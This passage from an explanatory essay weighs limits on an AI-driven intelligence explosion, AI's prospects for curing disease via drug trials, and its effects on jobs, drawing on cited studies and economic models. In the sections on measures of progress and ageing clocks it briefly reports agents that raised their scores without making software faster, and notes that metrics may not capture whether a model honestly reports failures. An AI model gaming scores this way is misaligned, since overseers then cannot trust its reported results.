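One alternative is synthetic data, which means text or practice problems that AI systems generate. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, where the check supplies information that wasn't in the human text.

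AI research suits this second method well, because an agent can quickly test a change to the training code. In biology, the equivalent test may be a laboratory experiment that takes months and produces unclear results.

Better data has already been a large part of AI progress. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than design did. Most of the gain from data came from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic data. AI researchers do this work without being experts in any other subject, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too, even in a loop that runs on software alone.

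Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may be a one-time gain, since nobody can remove the same junk twice. They are more hopeful about the practice tasks developers use after pretraining, which AI could help design. But companies now buy many of these tasks from specialists, and Patel's finding about pretraining doesn't show that AI researchers could replace those specialists.

A lot of useful knowledge isn't written down, particularly knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on the situation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make a model good at tasks whose results no algorithm can grade. A shortage of data could therefore keep the acceleration narrow.

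### Time

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. The most important seems to be the main training run, which GovAI says can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. If each were twice as capable as the last, ability would grow 16-fold a year, which is very fast, but the growth rate wouldn't increase.

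*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes what would likely happen if the time per generation can't fall below some minimum. Progress would speed up as AI replaces people and each generation takes less time. Once generations reach the minimum time, progress would settle into rapid exponential growth, and it would level off only when it reached some other limit. Progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

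Developers might get round the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. They could also shorten the run with more efficient methods. A threefold gain in efficiency would let a company reach the same ability in one month instead of three, but the company would give up the better model it could have trained in the full three months. GovAI found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can reduce the delay.

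An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, which makes the loop much faster. But the harness is only a small part of the system, and without changes to the model itself, these improvements would probably run out quickly.

Trammell (2026) argues more generally, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that some work has to happen in order. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Similarly, many computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't finish each one arbitrarily fast.

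Researchers also have to coordinate. A million AI researchers would be little better than a thousand if most of them tried the same ideas. AI researchers have some advantages over people in coordinating, since they can read one another's code and results immediately. But copies of the same model share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers to be more varied than a human team.

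How much the loop slows depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the loop doesn't slow. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the algorithms improve, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

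Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

### Whether AI research has good measures of progress

Anyone who wants AI to improve itself has to decide what counts as an improvement. Cindy Wu objected to Patel's forecast on these grounds, writing that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can't game. If so, people would still have the hardest job even if AI could raise any score they gave it.

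Patel replies that AI research already has good measurable proxies for general ability. One is how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, which is also what pretraining is meant to improve. Others are how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. None of these depends on a particular way of building AI.

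Patel adds that discoveries in AI tend to be useful well beyond the problem that led to them. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programming problems and are now useful for many other tasks. A loop aimed at a few narrow measures might therefore produce broad improvements.

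Patel also does not think that major advances always require exceptional insight. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about its central component, attention. AI might make similar advances by persistently combining ideas from neighbouring fields, as it has in mathematics.

These are good reasons to think AI research can progress a lot by improving scores. They don't fully answer Wu, because a measure can stop being informative once developers concentrate on it. AI nearly mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games within months, but ARC Prize still doesn't claim the winning system is an AGI. Someone had to notice what the games left out and think of a better test. A score for predicting unseen text is harder to inflate, but it doesn't measure whether a model will report its own failures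 honestly.

AI may be acquiring some of this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which AI models and human researchers chose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which projects are worthwhile.

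A poor measure probably wouldn't stop the loop. It could let the scores rise faster and faster while the abilities people wanted improved slowly.

### Chips, power and money

By definition, a software loop can run on the chips a company already has, but it may not get very far without new ones. Anthropic says present trends would lead to AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute", but doesn't consider this inevitable.

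Some methods help only in large training runs, which could hold the loop back. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else multiplied that by only about 2.6.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration:

C = min(A, T) × T

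Here C is the model's ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Improving them further adds nothing until the company gets more training compute. If real AI research worked anything like this, a loop running on a fixed set of chips would stop raising ability, even if it kept producing better algorithms.

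The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so either chip production has to speed up or the growth in training compute has to slow.

New chips would relieve a shortage of large experiments only if the company used them for experiments. If it made its main training runs bigger in proportion to the added chips, each experiment would need to be bigger too, and it could run no more of them than before.

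New chips and data centres take years to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Data centres also need electricity, and local opposition can stop their construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

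Money sets a limit even if chips and power are available. An expense that starts at 1% of a country's economic output and triples every year would exceed the entire output in less than five years, unless the economy also grew very quickly. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. If investors began to doubt that better models would earn enough, companies would have to slow their chip purchases long before spending reached the size of the economy.

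## Whether it could cure disease

To cure diseases, AI needs cells, animals and patients to experiment on, as well as the chips, data and time it needs to improve software. Their biological responses don't happen any faster when the researcher is brilliant. The best-known optimists accept this, but still expect medicine to defeat most diseases within about a decade of AI becoming powerful enough.

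### What Amodei and Hassabis expect

The most detailed forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period would begin once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can run as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026. In that case, the results would arrive between about 2031 and 2036. In a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought such AI could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

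Amodei thinks that a few major discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Often the discovery is a new tool for measuring or altering living things. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that insight was the main thing lacking, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubts that they could make them a hundred times as often, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

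CRISPR may be a more favorable example than most for the claim that AI could cure disease. There were a great many bacterial curiosities to study in the 1980s, and even a very clever biologist might have had to test a lot of them to find the one that, in hindsight, was obviously worth pursuing.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of it. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future* quotes him in April 2025 saying there was a good chance of curing or entirely preventing many diseases, perhaps within a decade. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". That August, in a statement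 quoted in *Cure all disease* (2026), he called improving health the most important use of AI and hoped it would help cure diseases like cancer. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic.

Isomorphic has no published trial results to support these hopes. Fortune (2025) described the company in July of that year as close to its first human trials, but seven months later its cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing. *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) places Isomorphic's promise to "solve all disease" in a 55-year series of similar promises from respected institutions. None came true, though most led to real but fairly mundane progress. Hassabis could still be right, since the earlier institutions had nothing like today's AI. But Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion partly on that promise, so it seems fair to ask for results in patients.

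### How a drug reaches patients

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Developers choose the protein, called the target, then design a molecule to fit it. They test the molecule on cells and animals, then on people in three phases of trials, before asking a regulator to approve it. The trial phase figures below come from the FDA, the American regulator, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

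| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Searching papers and genetic data for likely proteins | Experiments to confirm that the protein matters |
| Designing a molecule | Proposing molecules and predicting how they will behave | Making the best ones and testing them on cells |
| Animal tests | Predicting which molecules will be toxic | Waiting for benefits or harm to appear |
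| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | Trial design, recruitment, safety monitoring | Several months with 20 to 100 people |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | The same | Up to two years with up to several hundred patients |
| Phase 3: does it work better than the alternative? | The same | One to four years with 300 to 3,000 patients |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the documents | The regulator's decision |

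AI has already shortened the first two stages. The drug company Insilico Medicine reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for formal development, compared with two and a half to four years in the rest of the industry. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, admits that after that point the company moves no faster than others.

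Suppose a drug takes five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and review, or 12 years in all. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, that work takes six months and the whole process takes 7.5 years. Even if the laboratory work were instant, the trials and review would still take seven years. The same difficulty limits an AI company whose researchers still do part of the job at the old speed.

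### Why failures matter more than delays

According to the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% of those get through Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through Phase 3. Together, these rates mean that roughly 6% get through all three phases, so a company has to start trials on about 16 drugs to get one through. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a lower chance of success, below 5%, and an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million, including the cost of failures, for the three phases.

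Now suppose a company can afford to start trials on 16 drugs a year, which eventually brings it one success a year. With the 12-year process above, its total would grow like this:

| | First success | Total after 20 years | Total after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | Year 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Laboratory work ten times as fast | Year 7.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Twice the success rate in trials | Year 12 | 16 | 56 |

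Faster laboratory work brings every drug forward by four and a half years, which matters a great deal to people who are ill now. But the company still gets only one drug a year, because it can't afford more trials. A better success rate gives it more drugs a year for as long as it exists. Faster laboratory work could also improve the success rate, if the laboratory used the time it saved to weed out bad candidates before anyone paid for a trial.

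### Rentosertib

The best test so far is rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a little-studied protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took about 18 months to go from discovering the target to having a candidate for development. The drug then went through a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

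*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, with 71 patients. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took different doses of the drug. After 12 weeks, the researchers measured forced vital capacity, which is how much air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, it had risen by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

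That is a good result, but the groups were tiny. AJMC, a medical news outlet, gives the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group as a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. So the trial couldn't establish whether patients without the drug were getting worse, although patients with this disease nearly always do. The result also comes from only one of three dose groups, and having three makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, apart from an improvement in coughing at the same dose. Xu and colleagues asked for longer trials with more patients.

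Insilico gave the first dose in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have results in December 2029, and approval could come in September 2030. On that schedule, enrolment alone would take more than two years, over twice as long as each patient's treatment.

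If all goes to plan, patients will have waited nearly eleven years from when Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. Even if AI had done its 18 months of work in an afternoon, they would still have waited more than nine years.

### How other AI-designed drugs have done

One drug can't show whether AI picks better drugs in general. The most informative count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 compounds from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results:

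| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The intervals, calculated here by the standard exact method, are very wide. The Phase 1 rate looks much better than the 40% to 65% often quoted for ordinary drugs, but its interval just includes the FDA's 70%. The Phase 2 rate is about average for the industry, but ten drugs are too few to rule out that AI is much better or much worse.

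If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says that AI seems to produce molecules the body handles well but doesn't yet reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target. A less flattering explanation is that AI companies have mostly worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems were unlikely anyway. Based on the FDA's figures, raising the Phase 1 success rate to 87.5% while the later rates stayed the same would get about 8 drugs in 100 through all three phases instead of 6.

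The failures are consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that developers dropped DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. AI had picked out that drug for a disease that nobody understands well, which is where better insight would be most valuable.

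As of October 2026, no regulator in the United States had fully approved a drug that AI discovered. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. It also cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

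It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that found it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research says he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". An approval would be good evidence that computers can find a better molecule for a known target, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets. Rentosertib is a more direct test of that ability.

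A third candidate, Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895, is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due around the end of 2028. So a handful of late-stage results will be available by 2030. Until then, the claim that AI improves the odds of success rests on very few drugs.

### What researchers don't know about the body

Sceptics think the difficulty lies in biology and that more intelligence won't remove it. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that AI can cut the time for finding targets and first candidate molecules by 30% to 70%. Yet a drug's overall chance of approval is still around 8% to 12%, and they find no sign that AI has reversed the long rise in the cost of developing drugs. Thorstad uses that rise as his example of ideas getting harder to find. It happened over decades in which computing became vastly cheaper.

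AlphaFold has been very successful at predicting protein structures, but most of the problem of curing disease remains. Its database holds more than 214 million predicted structures, and working out one often used to take years. But it has trouble predicting how proteins change shape as they work, and it misplaces 7% to 20% of side chains, the small groups of atoms that often determine whether a drug will fit. Even with a perfect picture of a protein, a researcher wouldn't know whether blocking it would help somebody with Alzheimer's disease.

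To find out what causes a disease, researchers need data that mostly doesn't exist. A sick person's cells differ from a healthy person's in thousands of ways, and only some of those differences cause the disease. Amodei, a former biologist, concedes that data is scarce and compares the problem to particle physics, which has plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Smarter physicists might not help much, except by getting the next accelerator built sooner.

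He replies that AI needn't wait for data, because the AI he has in mind would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing better instruments. The tools behind today's drugs did only part of that job, so those drugs are not a fair test of his forecast and can't support it either. The agents described earlier, which spent six days on unpublished AI papers, chose poor data and kept going, which would be expensive in a laboratory.

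A second reply is that simulation could replace many of the experiments. Vince Hankes, a partner at the investment firm Thrive Capital, told Fortune (2026) in January that nobody would want to fly in an aeroplane designed by hand, yet people design all our drugs that way. But engineers have equations that describe how air flows over a wing, and nobody has comparable equations for a patient. Modellers can't yet fully reproduce even a roundworm's behaviour.

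A simulation doesn't have to cover the whole body to be useful, though. One that reliably predicted liver damage, for example, would rule out some drugs that would otherwise fail in human trials. That would save time and raise success rates, and chemists could build such a simulation well before anyone simulates a disease from beginning to end.

### Whether trials could be shorter

Amodei's most interesting reply concerns the trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is

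n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where s is how much patients normally differ from one another (the standard deviation) and d is the average difference the drug makes. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If d is a fifth of s, each group needs about 400 patients. If the drug is five times as good, so that d equals s, 16 are enough. A company could recruit them in weeks.

If AI found drugs with much larger effects, trials could be much smaller, but small trials can miss rare dangerous reactions. If a drug causes such a reaction in one person in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 16 people has less than a 2% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 people. Regulators could approve the drug and watch for reactions afterwards, as they already do to some extent, but someone would have to accept the risk.

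Small trials aren't necessarily quick, either. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised after nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But COVID was so widespread that researchers could tell within weeks whether a vaccine prevented infection. With a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds, they can't tell whether it works until enough people on the placebo have started to lose their memory.

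Amodei also thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay to trials, and suggests that AI could help improve the system or create places with simpler procedures. He expects better tests on cells and animals to reduce the number of attempts needed in people. Some of this seems likely to work, but it is harder to predict how far governments will simplify the rules, because that depends more on voters' tolerance for accidents than on intelligence.

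If trials and review still take seven years, only drugs designed in the first three years of Amodei's decade can reach patients before it ends, and their designers could not have learned from one another's trials. Amodei assumes about one year per drug from start to finish, which allows several attempts. His forecast therefore requires trials to become about seven times as fast, in addition to a tenfold increase in discoveries. The evidence so far does not address either requirement.

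### One disease, most diseases and ageing

"Curing disease" can mean several things, some harder than others. Curing one more disease would be nothing new, since doctors can already cure some kinds of leukaemia by reprogramming a patient's immune cells. It would be surprising if AI never contributed to a similar cure. Rentosertib might not be a cure even if the trial succeeds, because a drug can improve breathing for a year without removing the disease.

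Amodei forecasts progress against most diseases, but cures for only some of them. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections, prevention or cures for most genetic disease, and cures for most mental illness. He expects Alzheimer's to be preventable, but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He expects only better treatment for diabetes, heart disease and autoimmune conditions. He presents these forecasts as guesses made without a rigorous method.

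Cancer shows how ambitious the guesses are. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and concludes that at that pace we are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A 2% annual fall for 100 years would reduce the death rate by 87%. He thinks AI could reduce it by 95% or more, which would take nearly 150 years at the present pace. The difference between 87% and 95% matters because the easier cancers will presumably be eliminated first. Amodei expects some rare and difficult ones to remain.

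Ageing is the least certain case. Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150, and notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that most of that gain came from saving children. Once almost every child survives to old age, lifespans can keep rising only if we slow ageing itself, and the earlier gains are almost no evidence of whether that will work. His evidence from animals is better. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years, so no general biological law prevents long lives. Something about human bodies may still make them very difficult to achieve.

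Nobody could run an ordinary trial to see whether a drug lets people live to 150. Researchers would need a substitute measure, such as an "ageing clock", which estimates a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. Insilico uses such clocks to look for drug targets. Zhavoronkov thinks one target, TNIK, may be involved in more than 60 conditions, and he says it "looks like a longevity target" but that proving it will take many more experiments. The Phase 3 trial will collect protein data that could help.

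A drug could lower the clock's reading without slowing ageing, much as some of the agents described earlier raised their scores without making the software faster. Amodei says the field needs a measure that a drug can't improve unless it also slows ageing. To confirm that a measure meets this standard, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether those with slower clocks lived longer.

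## Whether it would take people's jobs

Amodei, who hopes that AI will defeat most diseases, also expects it to put many people out of work. In May 2025 he told Axios that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The usual answer is that machines have been taking over work for two centuries, and most people still have jobs.

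That history may not be a good guide, because earlier machines did only some tasks and left the rest to people. AI could do the same, which would be partial automation. It could also lead to full substitution, in which AI can do every task that anyone is paid for, so people who lose one job have no other kind of work to move to.

### When AI does part of a job

Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work of some service at almost no cost. If wages are the only expense and competition forces companies to pass on the saving, the price falls by 40%. If customers buy the same amount as before, companies need 40% fewer workers.

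Customers often buy more when the price falls, though. Economists measure how much more with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If a is the share of the work that AI takes over, then

new employment / old employment = (1 − a)^(1 − ε)

Here is what happens when a is 40%:

| Price elasticity (ε) | Amount sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | No change | Falls 40% |
| 0.5 | Up 29% | Falls 23% |
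| 1 | Up 67% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 115% | Rises 29% |

Tax returns are probably close to the top row, since people wouldn't file more of them if filing got cheaper. Software might be closer to the bottom, because many small businesses want programs they can't afford today.

The formula covers only one occupation. Even if employment there falls, customers can spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for other people. This is a good reason to doubt that partial automation would cause lasting mass unemployment, but the people who lose their jobs may not be able to do the new ones. AI may also take over mostly the tasks that companies give to beginners, in which case an occupation could grow and still hire fewer young people.

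### When AI can do all of it

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh treat all work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines take over tasks that need more and more computation. People can still do the automated tasks, but then they compete directly with machines.

An extreme version of the model makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose every product requires the same amount of every task, and a machine does an automated task exactly as fast as a worker. Pay is measured in units of output:

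| Share of tasks automated | Pay per worker, with 4 machines for each worker | Pay per worker, with 19 machines for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At first, automation raises pay. Only people can do the remaining tasks, so their labour limits output, and each worker makes more output possible as automation spreads. But when machines can do 90% of tasks and there are four machines per worker, there isn't enough human-only work for everyone. Some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, where nobody will pay them more than a machine costs for the same work. Competition for the remaining human-only jobs then lowers everyone's pay to that level.

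More machines can fix this. With 19 per worker, people are the bottleneck again and pay rises to 10. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. But once machines can do everything, more investment doesn't raise pay. Pay is 1 in both columns of the bottom row, even though total output per worker is 5 in one and 20 in the other.

In the full model, doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, so the change is less abrupt, but pay still rises and then falls. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If there are always harder tasks left for people, output and wages keep growing at roughly the pace of the past century. If AI can do everything within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows up to about ten times as fast, and wages collapse before AI can do every task. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a lot of work, perhaps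 most office jobs, but many of the remaining tasks are much harder to automate. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can therefore fall even without full automation, if automation goes too fast.

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what people would earn after AI can do all work and computing power has become abundant. A worker's pay ends up at or below

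A × C

where C is the amount of compute needed to replace the worker and A is what a unit of compute earns elsewhere in the economy. If it takes $5 of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, nobody will pay an accountant $50. An accountant who could also do something that takes $12 of computing would switch to that and could earn up to $12. People would do best in whatever work machines find most expensive, which might have little to do with what they trained for.

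Workers in this model are still paid, but their share of total income falls toward zero as computing power grows. If replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute, workers receive at most half of all income when the economy has 100 units, and at most 1% when it has 9,900. Nearly all the rest then goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo is more optimistic than Korinek and Suh about how much workers earn in total. He argues that AI can't leave workers as a group worse off than they were before it existed, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. This is only modest comfort, because in the table pay after full automation is the same as it was before any automation, and someone earning 10 just before machines learned the last tasks would lose nine-tenths of it.

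The zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that this breaks the argument, but he thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help increase the supply of such resources.

### Comparative advantage, scarce chips and the human touch

Economists have a well-known reason, called comparative advantage, to expect that people will always have something to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Similarly, it could make sense to leave some work to people even if AI were better at everything.

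This is true, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If software can do the secretary's job for 50 cents an hour, the secretary may still find work, but at 50 cents an hour. Restrepo adds that people and AI wouldn't keep to separate kinds of work forever. Suppose AI did all the research and people did all the deliveries. Research could keep doubling as companies added chips, but the amount of delivery work people could do would stay the same and limit growth in everything else. Eventually companies would gain by moving some of the computing to deliveries. Restrepo expects AI to end up doing some of every kind of work that growth depends on.

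Another possibility is that chips remain too scarce to replace most workers. Companies would then use the chips where they were most profitable and leave other jobs to people. In Restrepo's model, this leads to a fairly gentle transition, in which total wages rise throughout and workers have time to move out of each task as AI takes it over. The transition is much rougher if chips are plentiful and companies are waiting only for better algorithms. A whole occupation could then lose its work as soon as somebody found the right algorithm, while people whose jobs AI couldn't yet do would temporarily earn a lot more.

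An AI system doesn't have to do as much computation as a brain to do the same job, so a shortage of computing power may be less of an obstacle than Restrepo's figures suggest. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But GovAI roughly estimates that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of 20 million researchers.

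The cost of replacing a worker with AI will probably also fall. If the computing needed to do a job costs $100 an hour and gets four times cheaper each year, the rate that DeepMind's researchers called conservative, it will cost about $1.60 an hour after three years. New uses for AI could bid up the price of chips and slow this down, but scarce compute seems more likely to delay the loss of jobs than to prevent it permanently.

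The best reply may be that people will still want other people to do some jobs, however good the machines are. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. In their model, enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

Restrepo doubts that people would always prefer a human. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows you perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether you would still insist on a person. He expects people to keep doing some work, such as hospitality and live performance, but mainly because their pay would be too low for automation to be worthwhile. He therefore thinks this work couldn't be a source of rising wages.

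The disagreement is about whether enough computing power can make up for the absence of a person in the eyes of customers. If it can, the cost of that computing power limits what a worker can be paid. There is no such limit if, for example, a congregation wants a human priest at any price, and the priest's pay can then rise with the congregation's income. But this would support most workers only if people spent a large part of their money on human company and judgement. Those customers would also need an income, and by then most income would go to the owners of computers.

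### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has had small effects on employment overall since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, with one possible exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at the same set of companies. They ranked occupations by how many tasks in each a language model could do or help with.

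Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Most of it came from companies hiring fewer young people, and little from layoffs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

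Two details are consistent with AI causing the declines. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Young people also did worst in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which language models have learned from, while experienced workers did well in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

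Other details don't fit so well. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. That adjustment is hard to interpret, because the occupations that require a degree may be the ones AI is hurting. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate. The decline started from a peak in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT.

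*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found, in a separate national survey, that the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth relative to comparison groups. But the number itself had hardly changed. The gap opened because employment grew in the comparison groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their own results as early signs, not proof of what AI has caused. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

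A Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of both. They compared how these changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that hadn't. On average, chatbots saved 3% of working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and the researchers could rule out effects on pay or hours larger than 1%.

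Their update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), still found no effect on either after two years, this time ruling out anything above 2%. The same was true of early-career jobs. But the work itself had changed, because employers had given people new tasks such as checking what AI produced. The study is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

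Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab studied the whole American workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, it hadn't. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), this had started before AI was widely used. An update in early 2026 still found no sign of major disruption.

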